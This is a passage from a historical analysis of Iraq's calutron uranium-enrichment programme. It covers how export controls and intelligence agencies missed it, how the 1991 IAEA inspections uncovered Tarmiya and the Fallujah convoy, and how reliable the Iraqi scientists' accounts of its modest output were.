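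An invented example shows how strongly this could distort the evidence. Suppose Iraq placed 100 orders for centrifuge goods and 400 for calutron goods, and officials flagged one in ten of the centrifuge orders but only one in a thousand of the calutron orders. An analyst would expect ten reports about centrifuges and would have a 67 per cent chance of receiving none about calutrons. Every report would be accurate, but the analyst could not tell from them which method was Iraq's main effort.

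The analyst also could not conclude much from the absence of reports. Someone who initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a calutron programme, and then heard nothing, should still have put it at about 7 per cent. Yet both the agencies and outsiders forecast the date of a bomb from centrifuges alone. *A Mideast Dilemma*, an article by the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns for stricter export controls, estimated that an Iraqi bomb was at least four or five years away because Iraq would need that long to build enough centrifuges and get them running well.

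Iraq also adapted to the export-control lists. It chose calutrons partly because the equipment was uncontrolled, so its largest effort was in the area where suppliers' governments were collecting the least information. Its engineers chose individual goods in the same way. For example, they bought graphite slightly below nuclear grade because it needed no export permit.

The lists are only part of the explanation. According to the *New York Times* article *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), American analysts had discounted calutrons as slow and inefficient. An analyst who thought the method hopeless might have dismissed a report about it, and the Rochester pumps suggest that an ambiguous purchase could easily be mistaken for centrifuge equipment.

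### The centrifuge controls leaked too

Iraq built up a large stock of listed centrifuge materials, so listing an item did not guarantee that its purchase would draw attention. Davis and Kay called the abundance of such materials that inspectors found a "glaring failure" of controls on technology. In a lecture published as *Eye on Supply*, Kay (1993) said that Iraq had bought or made enough parts for at least 10,000 centrifuges. But according to CNS, Iraq had tested only single machines and had not settled on a design when the war began.

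One of the controlled materials was a very strong steel for the spinning part of the machine, and Iraq admitted importing 100 tons of it. When Kay pressed Jaffar to name the supplier, Jaffar showed him an invoice with the name removed. Iraq had paid only a couple of cents a pound above the world price. Kay inferred that the seller saw little risk in the deal, since a supplier who feared exposure would have charged more. This is one invoice, and the Iraqis chose to show it, but Kay's reading is consistent with the amount of steel Iraq imported.

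Officials also approved exports they should have questioned. Millhollin found two cases in which the Commerce Department licensed oscilloscopes on the Nuclear Referral List for export to Iraq without referring them to the interagency group. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* describes two applications from an exporter that had recently been in the news over an enrichment plant for Pakistan. The Commerce and Energy departments approved one in two months and the other in less than a month, without consulting the State or Defense departments.

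In a third case the manufacturer itself, the American company Consarc, told the Commerce Department in 1989 that it was about to sell Iraq a furnace that could help a nuclear programme. The department replied, apparently by mistake, that the sale needed no licence. The State Department alerted Customs only in June 1990, just before the shipment was due to leave, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*. On 1 July the Western allies dropped controls on thirty categories of equipment, including furnaces of this type, and the White House had to step in to stop the sale.

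The British government knowingly allowed some exports to Iraq. According to CNS, it let about 125 centrifuge magnets go there so that it could monitor their use. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks recounts how a British trial over machine tool exports collapsed when the defence showed that the government had known their purpose and encouraged them.

Control lists gave analysts only a partial view of Iraq's centrifuge programme. Much of the centrifuge trade went unnoticed, and the agencies missed the centrifuge site at Furat. Still, a list that misses many purchases can reveal that a programme exists. A few seizures, together with the reports from Germany, convinced analysts that Iraq wanted centrifuges, though they greatly underestimated how much it already had. No comparable run of seizures pointed to calutrons.

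### Should the quantities have given it away?

Davis and Kay left open whether the intelligence agencies should have noticed the quantities Iraq bought. Iraq evidently thought they might, since it disguised purchases that were legal.

Analysts probably could not have spotted the programme from its power supplies, because Iraq bought few and copied the rest, and ordinary demand would have hidden those purchases. Most power supplies still need no export licence, according to a guide from the US Department of Energy, although suppliers now control those designed for calutrons. Analysts had a better chance with iron, since Iraq imported thousands of tonnes of it. But six companies shared the orders, and a state electrical body was a believable buyer of heavy iron parts. The foundry with two matching orders could have seen that something was odd, though it had no obvious reason to think of uranium.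 To see the pattern, somebody would have had to collect records of unlicensed sales from several countries and compare them, and no agency is known to have done so.

The copper orders were probably the best opportunity to detect the programme. Between 1983 and 1990 a single Finnish company, Outokumpu, supplied Iraq with about 800 tonnes of specially made conductor for the magnet coils. Iraqi officials said after the war that these orders had worried them because the product was so specialised, but that the company never seemed suspicious. They may have exaggerated their own cunning or the suppliers' lack of curiosity. But one telephone call to Outokumpu would have revealed how much copper Iraq was buying and in what form. An expert on large magnets might then have asked what Iraq needed it for, and calutrons would have been one of the few plausible answers.

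## What inspectors found in 1991

Iraq's calutrons were still secret when the Gulf War ended in February 1991. The ceasefire terms then gave inspectors broader access than the IAEA had ever had in Iraq. On 3 April the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare its weapons of mass destruction and the plants that could make them. Inspectors could go to any site, whether or not Iraq had declared it, and forbid all movement in or out while they were there. Iraq accepted on 6 April. On 18 April it denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons, although the IAEA had been checking the highly enriched uranium in Iraq's reactor fuel for years. On 27 April it admitted to some material and facilities that the agency had not known about.

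The IAEA had never done this kind of work. Hans Blix, its director general, set up an Action Team of six people, two of them clerical staff. According to Thorne, a member, the team knew little beyond what the agency had seen on its visits to Tuwaitha. Governments began to give the team edited intelligence, which the agency's directors had previously refused to take. This intelligence reflected the analysts' assumption about method, and one of the team's first objectives was to trace a suspected centrifuge enrichment programme.

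### Tuwaitha and Tarmiya in May

The first inspectors, 34 people from 20 countries, worked in Iraq from 15 to 21 May. At Tuwaitha, bombers had hit every important building. American intelligence had not known in April where the reactor fuel was, but one group of inspectors soon found most of it. Iraqi staff had moved the used fuel out at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. They showed the inspectors where it was and helped to measure it.

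The group that examined the buildings found that Iraqis had removed the equipment. There were also signs that they had wrecked some buildings further after the bombing, scattered rubble from elsewhere over them and burned records. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991), its report to the Security Council on the first two inspections, describes two ruins that were still informative. Iraqi officials said that Building 80 had housed work on ion sources and magnets, and that they had planned to run a cyclotron there. This cover story was close to the truth, because ion sources and magnets are the main parts of a calutron. But the building had a 7.4-megawatt electricity supply and more cooling than the declared work seemed to need. Building 85, supposedly for chemical research, had an unusually large ventilation system. By the time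 a second team arrived in June, Iraqi crews had levelled both sites and even torn out a heavy reinforced-concrete floor.

On 20 May inspectors also went to Tarmiya, which American analysts had thought during the war might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory. Davis and Kay report that the team ruled out both. Iraq said the site made electrical transformers, but the inspectors had seen a huge electrical supply and long rows of identical distribution cabinets, far more than such a factory would use. They left Iraq without knowing what the site was for.

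### Reading the buildings at Tarmiya

The largest hall, which the inspectors called Building 33, measured about 80 by 120 metres. Two smaller buildings, one on each side, held a total of 132 one-megawatt transformers, which drew their power from a 175-megawatt substation on the site. The cables to the transformers ran underground, as did the line that fed the site from a larger substation several kilometres away. Overhead photographs could have shown the halls but not the cables that supplied them with so much power.

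Inside, two long raised platforms ran along the hall, with heavy cranes overhead and a supply of purified, cooled water. There was no sign of the metalworking or coil-winding equipment that a transformer factory needs. A smaller hall had a similar layout and 25 transformers of its own, which suggested a second stage to finish the enrichment. The other main buildings were for chemical processing and had massive air filters suited to catching fine particles.

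Each of these features had an innocent explanation on its own. A metal smelter uses a great deal of electricity, and many chemical works filter their air. The IAEA thought it unusual to find both on one site. A calutron plant needs filters as well as a large power supply, because its chemists have to recover the uranium that misses the collector without letting radioactive dust escape.

Tarmiya had neither military defences nor the several rings of fencing that analysts might have expected around a secret weapons plant. Inspectors later learned that the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone, so the plant had less need for fences.

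### The defector

While the first team was in Iraq, a man fled the country and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. American officials said that summer that he was young, had trained abroad, and had gone home in May 1990 to bring out his family. The authorities put him to work in the nuclear programme instead. He knew many of its sites and confirmed that Tarmiya was meant for large-scale production and that the pilot work had been done at Tuwaitha.

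He was much less reliable on how much uranium the machines had enriched. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq May Have Produced Enough Uranium for 2 Bombs* reported in late June that he had seen the equipment but had only heard about the enriched uranium. One official compared him to a car worker who fits a single component and then tells people how fast the car can go.

Davis and Kay say that his testimony made it "much easier" to piece the puzzle together. That modest claim fits the order of events, since the inspectors had already noticed the electricity supplies at Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. He could name the method that explained the oddities they had found. He also made that method credible. Most specialists thought that no modern state would bother with calutrons, and the word of someone who had worked on them was more convincing than an inference from cables and cranes.

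### Particles from the hostages

American officials may have had a hint several months earlier. After invading Kuwait, Iraq held Western hostages, some of them near nuclear sites, and released them in December 1990. In mid-1991 an American official said that particles removed from the hostages had contained evidence of calutron work, but that it was not considered conclusive until more direct information arrived.

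Such particles could in principle identify the enrichment method. In a calutron, very little uranium-235 strays into the collector pocket for uranium-238, so the uranium there is extremely depleted, with nearly all its uranium-235 removed. Centrifuge and diffusion plants usually leave considerably more uranium-235 in their waste. A speck of extremely depleted uranium would therefore be a strong sign of a calutron, and inspectors in Iraq collected soil and other samples to look for it. Officials would not say whether the hostage particles were extremely depleted.

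If the story is true, the United States had physical evidence of calutrons a month before the bombing began. But the target list on the eve of the war included neither Tarmiya nor Ash Sharqat, which suggests that the planners did not know this. The story also depends on one unnamed official, who spoke when the agencies had good reason to show that they had not missed everything. It is plausible, because separators were running at Tarmiya by late 1990, but unconfirmed.

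### Discs on trucks, and the veterans of Oak Ridge

American reconnaissance supplied the next clue. According to Thorne, Iraqi crews dug up large disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha and took them away immediately after the first team left. Davis and Kay describe crews repeatedly burying, uncovering and moving such objects near both Tuwaitha and Tarmiya during May and early June. Observers spotted more than twenty of them on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks carrying boxes under tarpaulins. The discs were the iron poles of calutron magnets, several metres across. Iraq had hidden them from the bombers and then had to hide them from inspectors, but moving them made them much easier to see from above.

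Experts who had worked on the American calutrons during the Second World War studied the photographs that the first team had taken at Tarmiya. According to a Y-12 history column, officials asked the Oak Ridge veteran John Googin, a chemist, to help review inspection data and photographs in 1991, and he quickly identified the places where Iraq was trying to build plants like the wartime one. Jasny recalls in *John M. Googin 1922-1994*, a memorial tribute, that Googin's first job in 1944 was to recover the large share of uranium-235 that had settled in the wrong parts of the plant. He would therefore have known why a calutron hall needs a chemical plant next door.

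The column also claims that missiles then destroyed all the sites Googin had identified, which is almost certainly wrong. No inspection data existed before May 1991, and by then air raids had already destroyed Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. The claim does not fit later events either. The IAEA's *The Implementation of Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1993) records a cruise missile attack on 17 January 1993, after which inspectors checked the machine tools they had under seal at a factory called Al Rabiya. The same document describes Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat as destroyed former nuclear sites where Iraq was planning or building non-nuclear facilities. The column may reverse the order of events, or confuse the 1993 attack with the wartime raids. Its account of Googin's review is more credible, because it agrees with what Thorne says about the Manhattan Project experts. Jasny's tribute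 does not mention Iraq.

### Abu Ghraib and Fallujah

The second inspection began on 22 June and aimed to catch Iraq in possession of the discs. Maurizio Zifferero led a smaller team of 18 people from eight countries until Kay took over on 26 June. American officials had told the IAEA and UNSCOM that Iraq was using a military base at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, to store enrichment equipment temporarily.

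The team arrived at the base on 23 June, having given Iraq at least six hours' notice. Guards refused to let them in. The inspectors photographed boxes through the fence and heard heavy machinery starting up as they went round the outside looking for better angles. Iraq turned them away again on 25 June. When it admitted them on 26 June, the base was empty.

Meanwhile, on 24 June, inspectors had gone back to Tarmiya and visited Al Hamath, a site just outside the earth bank around Tuwaitha. An Iraqi officer said that Al Hamath was a truck repair shop, and Iraqi officials later said it was a machine shop. It had two tall halls, a power supply of more than a megawatt and a large water-cooling system. Neither building had been damaged in the war, yet Iraqi workers had emptied both down to the walls and taken up parts of the concrete floors. They had left the cranes, which were the same type as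 those at Tarmiya. One had the name of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission on it, and one was strongly magnetised. The team concluded that Iraq had tested magnets there.

The American delegate described his government's evidence to the Security Council on the evening of 26 June. According to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991), he listed statements from a former Iraqi nuclear official, the results of the May inspection, photographs, and Iraq's long record of trying to buy sensitive nuclear items illegally. The purchases, mostly for centrifuges, helped to show that Iraq wanted bomb material, but the other three kinds of evidence led to the calutrons.

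Two days later the inspectors went without notice to a military transport compound at Fallujah, west of Baghdad. According to *U.N. to Send Special Mission to Baghdad* (1991), a news report from that day, the United States suspected that Iraq had moved the equipment there from Abu Ghraib. Davis and Kay believe this was the first no-notice on-site inspection anywhere. The guards again refused entry, but they let some of the team climb a water tower just inside the fence. From the top the inspectors saw a long line of trucks leaving through the back of the compound into the desert. Other inspectors drove some 30 kilometres round the site and caught up with the convoy. The drivers had left in such a hurry that much of the equipment was uncovered, and several vehicles had stalled. Iraqis fired shots, and plainclothes security men stopped and searched the photographers, who kept their film.

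Accounts of the convoy's size differ. Davis and Kay, who were both at Fallujah, give approximately 100 trucks, and Thorne gives nearly a hundred heavy vehicles. A press account from July gives 60 to 80. The UN Security Council's statement that evening, in its *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Sixth Meeting* (1991), mentions "loaded vehicles leaving the site" without giving a number. The figure of about 100 is better because it comes from people who were there and whose colleagues photographed the whole convoy.

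When the UN demanded to see the trucks, Iraq assembled a different convoy at Fallujah and let the inspectors examine it. They took two days to establish that it did not contain what they had photographed.

### Iraq's declaration and the second plant

After the photographs, Iraq could hardly deny the programme. A UN mission that included Blix flew to Baghdad, and on 5 July the UN secretary-general announced that Saddam Hussein had promised full compliance, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Again Vows U.N. Access to Nuclear Sites* reported. On 7 July, as a third team started work, Iraqi officials gave its leader a list of equipment and its locations.

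Iraq admitted that it had worked on electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment. It also declared a few grams of separated plutonium, some of it made secretly in a reactor at Tuwaitha that the IAEA was inspecting, and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that the agency had not known about. Some of the uranium was a by-product of Iraq's fertiliser industry, and the rest came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. Iraq still maintained that it had kept to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that the work was for civilian purposes.

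The inspectors spent much of July in the desert checking the list. Iraqi crews had buried most of the equipment at scattered sites and tried to blow some of it up, but the iron in the magnets was too thick for even modern explosives to destroy. Iraqi engineers now used drawings and seminars to explain their machines.

On 14 July Iraq added a list of the factories that had made parts, and the next day inspectors were at Ash Sharqat. Iraq had built the complex as a copy of Tarmiya, using the Yugoslav company's plans. Bombers had destroyed the site during the war, and an American memo written days after the fighting stopped listed it among the nuclear targets to hit if the bombing resumed. The inspectors therefore established the purpose of a site that was already known and under suspicion. In comments on the IAEA's report, which the United Nations circulated, Iraq said that it had designed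 Ash Sharqat as an alternative to Tarmiya and had installed separators only at Tarmiya because builders finished that site first.

Davis and Kay's figure of 500 kilometres between Ash Sharqat and Tarmiya cannot be right, because Ash Sharqat lies between Tikrit and Mosul, and Mosul, further north, is only about 350 kilometres from Baghdad. A press account from July 1991 puts Ash Sharqat about 200 kilometres north of Baghdad, which is slightly low but much more accurate.

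### Eight separators and 600 grams

When Tarmiya was bombed, eight separators were running in its main hall and workers were assembling another 17. Iraq declared five more that its workshops had made, for a total of 30. The IAEA first estimated from the size of the platforms that the hall could hold about 100. Iraq said the maximum was 70, in two rows of 35, and Davis and Kay use this figure.

Installation had begun in January 1990, at roughly one separator a month. At that pace Iraq would have needed almost six years to fill the hall, though the 17 separators being assembled suggest that work was speeding up. The eight machines were at different stages of development and had not reached their planned performance. In one of them the ion sources were available 15 to 25 per cent of the time, against a target of 55 per cent. Engineers were assembling a smaller separator for the second stage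 but had never tested it.

Iraq declared that Tarmiya had produced about 600 grams of uranium in total, enriched on average to 4 per cent. That contains 24 grams of uranium-235, roughly a thousandth of the IAEA's "significant quantity". The same weight of natural uranium would contain about four grams. Iraq had made less than a gram of uranium enriched above 10 per cent.

Iraq appeared to have made far less enriched uranium than the first reports had suggested. In late June a source in touch with the UN team told the Los Angeles Times that Iraq might have made 40 pounds (18 kilograms) or more of weapon-grade uranium, though American technical experts doubted it. Other newspapers attributed a figure of 40 kilograms to the defector. A leaked American estimate of 12 kilograms turned out to be a worst case. It assumed that production had started soon after the research did and that the machines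 were much better than experts at the national laboratories thought possible. By mid-July the inspectors' best estimate was at most three kilograms, and even this assumed that the experimental calutrons at Tuwaitha had run at a very high rate, without stopping, for at least two years.

Iraq's declared figure could still be too low, since the same officials had spent months lying. On their fourth visit, from late July, inspectors toured the heavy workshops and found that their possible rate of production matched the quantity of equipment Iraq had declared, according to the IAEA's report, which the United Nations circulated. That makes a large hidden stock of separators unlikely. It is weaker evidence about how much uranium Iraq made, because a machine's output depends on how long and how well it runs.

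Estimates of what a finished Tarmiya would have produced also differ. Davis and Kay estimate 15 to 30 kilograms a year of uranium enriched to more than 90 per cent. In its comments to the Security Council, Iraq put the main hall's planned output at 102 kilograms a year of uranium enriched to 12 per cent, containing 12.2 kilograms of uranium-235. Even if the second stage had lost no uranium-235, this would have made about 13.5 kilograms at 90 per cent, below the bottom of Davis and Kay's range. Iraq had an obvious motive to quote a low number, but neither figure is a measurement, because nobody ever ran 70 separators there.

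### The papers in the car park

Throughout the summer Iraq denied that it had meant to build a bomb. Inspectors found almost no documents at any of the laboratories and factories they visited, because officials of the weapons project, cover name Petrochemical-3, had been moving the records before the inspectors arrived.

In September a team of 45 led by Kay went to look for those records, acting on information from intelligence agencies. At dawn on 23 September it raided an office building in Baghdad and found reports on weapon design. The next morning it found the project's personnel and purchasing files in buildings across the street from hotels that inspection teams had been using for months. Iraqi security men kept the inspectors in the car park for four days, in scenes televised around the world, and some of the team read documents to headquarters over the telephone. The two sides eventually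 agreed to copy the papers, and about 70,000 pages went to Vienna for analysis. Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the papers revealed an "advanced and sophisticated" weapons programme, and that Iraqi officials had taken some documents back by force.

By then the calutrons were no longer a secret, but the documents established what they were for by connecting the project to Al Atheer, where Iraq had planned to develop and test the bomb itself. On 14 October Iraq acknowledged that it had done research on weapons, and a week later it admitted that it had built Al Atheer partly for that work.

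### Whether inspectors found the programme alone

In its July report, the IAEA said the second team had concluded from the evidence it gathered that Iraq was running an undeclared electromagnetic programme. This is a fair description of the proof, since the team had examined the buildings and photographed the magnets, and no government had to ask the Security Council to trust a secret source. But the inspectors had a great deal of help in knowing where to go. UNSCOM designated the sites they visited outside Tuwaitha, partly using intelligence from member states. American officials told them about Abu Ghraib and also suspected Fallujah. Intelligence also led them to the documents in September.

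The intelligence agencies had not uncovered the programme alone either, and perhaps could not have. They had watched Tarmiya during the war without working out what it was, and a visit to the site in May ruled out both of their guesses. Inspections also gave the agencies more to see, because Iraq dug up the discs as soon as the first team had left. Most of the figures, including the 600 grams and the number of separators, came from Iraq itself, after the photographs and the threat of stronger sanctions had made silence risky.

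It is harder to say whether the inspectors would have worked out the method without the defector. They knew about the electricity supplies and the cooling systems, and they had an Iraqi statement that Building 80 had been for ion sources and magnets. An expert on accelerators would probably have put these together eventually, but the inspectors' experience with centrifuges suggests it could have taken much longer. They had the same powers there but no early account from an insider. According to the IAEA, Iraqi officials first acknowledged in November 1992 that the engineering centre at Rashdiya had helped design centrifuges, and inspectors did not understand its importance until 1995. The comparison is imperfect, because a centrifuge workshop needs no 175-megawatt substation and is easier to disguise. But in 1991 Iraq was destroying buildings and burying machines faster than the inspectors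 could reach them, so even a few months' delay might have left them with much less to find.

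## What Iraqi scientists and defectors said

By July 1991 Iraqi engineers were explaining their machines to inspectors they had been trying to deceive a few weeks earlier. Inspectors could already tell from the buildings and magnets what Iraq was making, but only the people involved could explain why it had chosen calutrons and how soon it expected to have a bomb. Their accounts need checking, because they had reputations to protect, those still in Iraq worked for a dangerous government, and some later had books to sell. The best check is the programme's own paperwork. Inspectors seized some of it in Baghdad in September 1991, and Iraq handed over much more in 1995.

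### Jaffar and the Osirak raid

Jaffar, who led the programme, traced it to Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in June 1981. Albright, who took part in the inspections and interviewed several of the Iraqis, reports in *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) that Jaffar called the raid a good catalyst and said the programme could not have gone ahead without it. Davis and Kay heard Jaffar complain that nobody had punished Israel or compensated Iraq for a $750 million loss. He told them that the government had moved from reactors to enrichment because enrichment would leave the country with trained staff and useful industries.

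Jaffar was in detention during the raid. In an account he later expanded into a memoir, *The Assignment*, he said that Saddam Hussein sent for him that September and told him to build a secret programme using only Iraqi staff. The raid clearly mattered, but the talk of industrial benefits sounds like the official line of 1991, when Iraq was still claiming that the work was civilian. In late 1981, Iraq set the goal of building production units that could each make 15 kilograms a year of uranium enriched to 93 per cent.

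Iraqi interest in the method also seems to be older than the raid. According to Albright, Iraqi scientists were already evaluating enrichment methods before June 1981, and had worked on related subjects in the 1970s. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) describes a 1979 visit to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, where Jaffar had done research. An Iraqi engineer sent by Jaffar asked detailed questions about how CERN had built a large magnet for one of its experiments. André Gsponer, a young physicist there, heard about the visit from a colleague and concluded that Iraq wanted calutrons. He says he named Iraq in a paper for a 1980 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, but could not interest the disarmament community.

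If so, he is an exception to Davis and Kay's statement that independent experts had overlooked the method. His account needs some caution, because he and his co-authors wanted to show that Western governments had tolerated the Iraqi programme, and the newspaper article that made the visit public appeared four years after inspectors found the calutrons. The physicist who answered the engineer's questions saw no particular significance in them and said the information was in published papers. Iraq also ended up with a different magnet design. Still, the account fits the other signs of early interest. The raid probably turned a few scientists' exploratory work into a funded programme with a deadline.

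### Why calutrons came first

Iraqi scientists finished comparing enrichment methods in the second half of 1981 and put calutrons first. Albright lists the advantages they saw:

- The open literature described the method well, and its basic scientific problems looked manageable.
- Iraq could design and make the main equipment for prototypes itself.
- The uranium compound it needed was fairly easy to produce and handle.
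- Separators worked independently, so a breakdown in one would not stop the others.
- The method could use uranium that another process had already partly enriched.
- The software and main equipment were not on export control lists, which made them easy to buy.

Calutrons are also large and stationary, which suited inexperienced engineers. The planners thought centrifuges were too difficult. Gaseous diffusion, their second choice, was already proven in industry, but Iraq lacked the know-how and would have needed many controlled items that it could not make. The planners also knew that calutrons took a long time to develop, cost a lot, needed much labour and wasted uranium.

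This list doesn't include cheap electricity, which was Davis and Kay's own explanation of why the method suited Iraq. It probably did make the running costs easier to accept.

The published American data helped, though the best-known story about them concerns a later period. Imad Khadduri, who coordinated the programme's scientific documents, tells it in his memoir, *Iraq's Nuclear Mirage*, and Hanley (2003) retold it for the Associated Press in *Atoms for Peace by U.S. gave nuclear key to Iraq* after interviewing him. In 1956 the United States gave Iraq a library of nuclear literature under Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's scheme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The library included about thirty Manhattan Project books and reports, which Khadduri found in 1987 in a box in a locked storeroom at Tuwaitha. He then arranged for Iraqi students in Geneva to collect 164 calutron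 patents from the World Intellectual Property Organization.

Khadduri is a reliable source on papers he handled himself, but the box of documents cannot explain why Iraq chose calutrons, because Iraq had made that choice six years earlier. Its first small machine had separated uranium in January 1986. The documents more likely helped engineers who were already in difficulty. Hanley's article also describes Tarmiya as "slowly producing bomb material" when the war began, but the uranium made there was enriched to an average of only 4 per cent.

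### Did Iraq look for a method nobody was watching?

After the raid, Iraq decided to keep any undeclared work as secret as possible. Iraqis later told inspectors that they had rejected gaseous diffusion partly because they could not buy what they needed without attracting attention. This is the strongest testimony that fear of detection influenced the choice of method.

Other accounts of why Iraq gave up on diffusion do not mention detection. Iraq formally declared that it did so because of the scale of the technology and manufacturing that a plant would require. Khidhir Hamza, who had headed the theoretical group on diffusion, told Albright that a planned experiment failed because the porous barrier clogged. Engineers might well have preferred to tell inspectors that foreign governments were too vigilant rather than admit that their equipment had failed.

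Iraq's later conduct is hard to reconcile with a plan to use only methods that nobody was watching. It worked on diffusion for years even though the equipment was controlled. From 1987 it pursued centrifuges, the method that Western governments watched most closely, and hired German experts to help. It seems to have taken up each method when it thought it might master it.

The lack of export controls on calutron equipment was a factor in 1981, but Albright's summary mentions it because it would make buying easy. It also helped with concealment, and the planners did not have to decide which advantage mattered more. Nothing in Jaffar's statements to inspectors or in Albright's summary suggests that Iraq picked calutrons because foreign analysts had dismissed them. Concealment influenced how Iraq built its plants more than it influenced the choice of calutrons. Iraq buried Tarmiya's power lines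 to hide how much electricity the site would use, and it used only Iraqi builders at Ash Sharqat, the second plant. Albright thinks Iraq wanted two sites so that one might survive if an enemy found and destroyed the other.

### What the scientists told Saddam

Mahdi Obeidi led the diffusion group and later the centrifuge work. His memoir, *The Bomb in My Garden*, is named after the centrifuge documents and parts he buried at home after the war. In August 1987 his group left the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, where Jaffar was based, moved to Rashdiya, and began reporting to Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law. Inspectors attributed the split mainly to personal conflict with Jaffar and to the group's belief that the calutrons were progressing too slowly. Obeidi and his colleagues complained that Jaffar was committed mainly to calutrons. According to Hamza, Obeidi had boasted to Kamel that he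 could enrich uranium by diffusion, failed, and blamed Jaffar for not supporting him.

Both men had reasons to blame each other, but Obeidi was right that the calutrons were in trouble. *Unclear Physics*, by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, describes a meeting of the Atomic Energy Commission in April 1987. The scientists had promised Saddam in 1985 that they would make a major breakthrough by 1990, but Jaffar told his senior colleagues at the meeting that they would miss the deadline. The pilot trials were not giving reliable results, and other methods had made little progress because calutrons had taken most of the resources. The discussion lasted for hours, and participants later remembered the meeting as the most stressful of the programme. According to the extract published by Braut-Hegghammer (2016), nobody passed the report on to Saddam.

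The programme expanded anyway. An Iraqi document dates the main construction contract for Tarmiya to that month, although by another account the Yugoslav builders were there from 1986. Also in April 1987, Kamel's organisation set up a project to study what Iraq would need to build a weapon, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear* (2004), part of the report by the American-led team that searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. If Saddam did not know how badly the work was going, an informant in his office would not have known either, and might have alerted Western agencies to the calutrons while greatly exaggerating their progress.

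Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, argues that this was typical of regimes in which a dictator concentrates power, because doing so weakens the institutions that could check on a complex project. Scientists can then report selectively, and rival agencies blame one another for delays. Kamel, who took over the whole weapons programme in late 1988, threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays but never carried out the threat. He made more difference by ignoring Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help.

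People who worked on a failed project may prefer to blame their managers, and some of the delays had technical causes. Tarmiya was short of trained staff, its ion sources were unreliable, and workshops had made some of the vacuum parts badly. Better management would not have removed all of these problems, though it might have exposed them before Iraq committed to a factory. The argument that management was at fault is strongest on the neglect of other methods and the wide gap between what the scientists promised and what they knew.

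### What the machines produced

Jaffar overstated the programme's success to the inspectors as well. In 1991 he told them that Iraq's separators were, or soon would be, better than the American ones, and he led them to believe that his engineers had solved many of the problems in starting and running the machines. Davis and Kay, who interviewed the engineers at length, wrote that the engineers had "asked and solved the relevant questions" with their prototypes. But Albright found persistent breakdowns through 1989 and 1990 recorded in the monthly progress reports that inspectors had seized.

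Inspectors overestimated the calutrons' output partly because they misunderstood the term "availability". Iraq had declared that some of the machines at Tuwaitha reached an availability of 35 per cent, and inspectors first took this to mean that they ran at full output for 35 per cent of the time. Iraq meant the share of each run in which a machine was collecting uranium, at whatever rate, excluding the time between runs. Albright calculated that the machines' output in 1990 was equivalent to running at full design current for about 15 per cent of the time.

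Tarmiya did worse, making only about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4 per cent in November 1990, its best month. That was roughly a twentieth of what its eight separators were designed to produce, and it contained six grams of uranium-235. Iraq planned on 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium for its first goal, which would contain about 14 kilograms of uranium-235. At November's rate, the eight separators would have needed about 190 years to collect that much, and a full hall of 70 would have needed 22. Any estimate of a bomb within a few years therefore depends on Iraq installing the remaining separators and making them work far better.

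In mid-1991, officials leaked claims that Iraq had made 40 or 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but within weeks inspectors put the maximum at three. That summer, Albright and Mark Hibbs noted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the 12-kilogram figure reached newspapers just before the Pentagon announced a list of further bombing targets. They accused American officials of exaggerating the threat for political reasons. Later evidence is consistent with their scepticism about the numbers, but it cannot establish why officials leaked them.

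By Iraq's account, Tuwaitha and Tarmiya together made about 1.3 kilograms of enriched uranium. It contained about 73 grams of uranium-235, roughly 0.3 per cent of the IAEA's "significant quantity". Only 7.3 grams was highly enriched, all from one machine at Tuwaitha in 1989. Davis and Kay's figure of less than a gram above 10 per cent seems to refer to Tarmiya alone. The monthly reports are better evidence for Iraq's totals than its officials' word, because staff wrote them before the war for colleagues who needed to know what was going wrong.

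The Iraq Survey Group's chapter says that Iraq was producing only "micrograms" of enriched uranium at Tarmiya when the programme ended, which conflicts with the hundreds of grams that Iraq declared and the monthly reports recorded. This report uses Albright's figures, though the group is a better guide to what happened after 1991, its main subject.

### Hamza

Hamza said that Iraq made the small batch of highly enriched uranium in 1989 as a trick to protect Jaffar from growing criticism. Albright found that the production records fitted this explanation, because the machine suddenly made such material and never did so again. Some of Hamza's testimony is therefore useful on the early programme, where documents can support or contradict him.

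Hamza's later claims are much less reliable. He left Iraq in 1994, presented himself in the United States as the former head of the bomb programme, and told the Senate in 2002 that Iraq had enough uranium to build three weapons by 2005. Khadduri accused him of greatly exaggerating his role, and Kamel called him a professional liar. Kamel was not a neutral witness, but personnel records that inspectors seized show that Jaffar was in charge. Hamza also said that work on gaseous diffusion had continued and progressed in the 1990s. The Iraq Survey Group, which had access to the sites and to many of the scientists, concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it.

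### How long a bomb would have taken

Iraq had two ways to get the material, which would have given different dates for a first weapon. In a 1988 plan, it hoped to have one by the summer of 1991. A 1987 study had suggested that Tarmiya could make enough material by then, but only if Iraq fed it slightly enriched uranium. The amount in the study was almost the same as a stock from Italy that Iraq held under safeguards. The study's author denied knowing about the Italian stock, and Iraq did not divert it. Iraq said its attempts to buy such uranium elsewhere failed.

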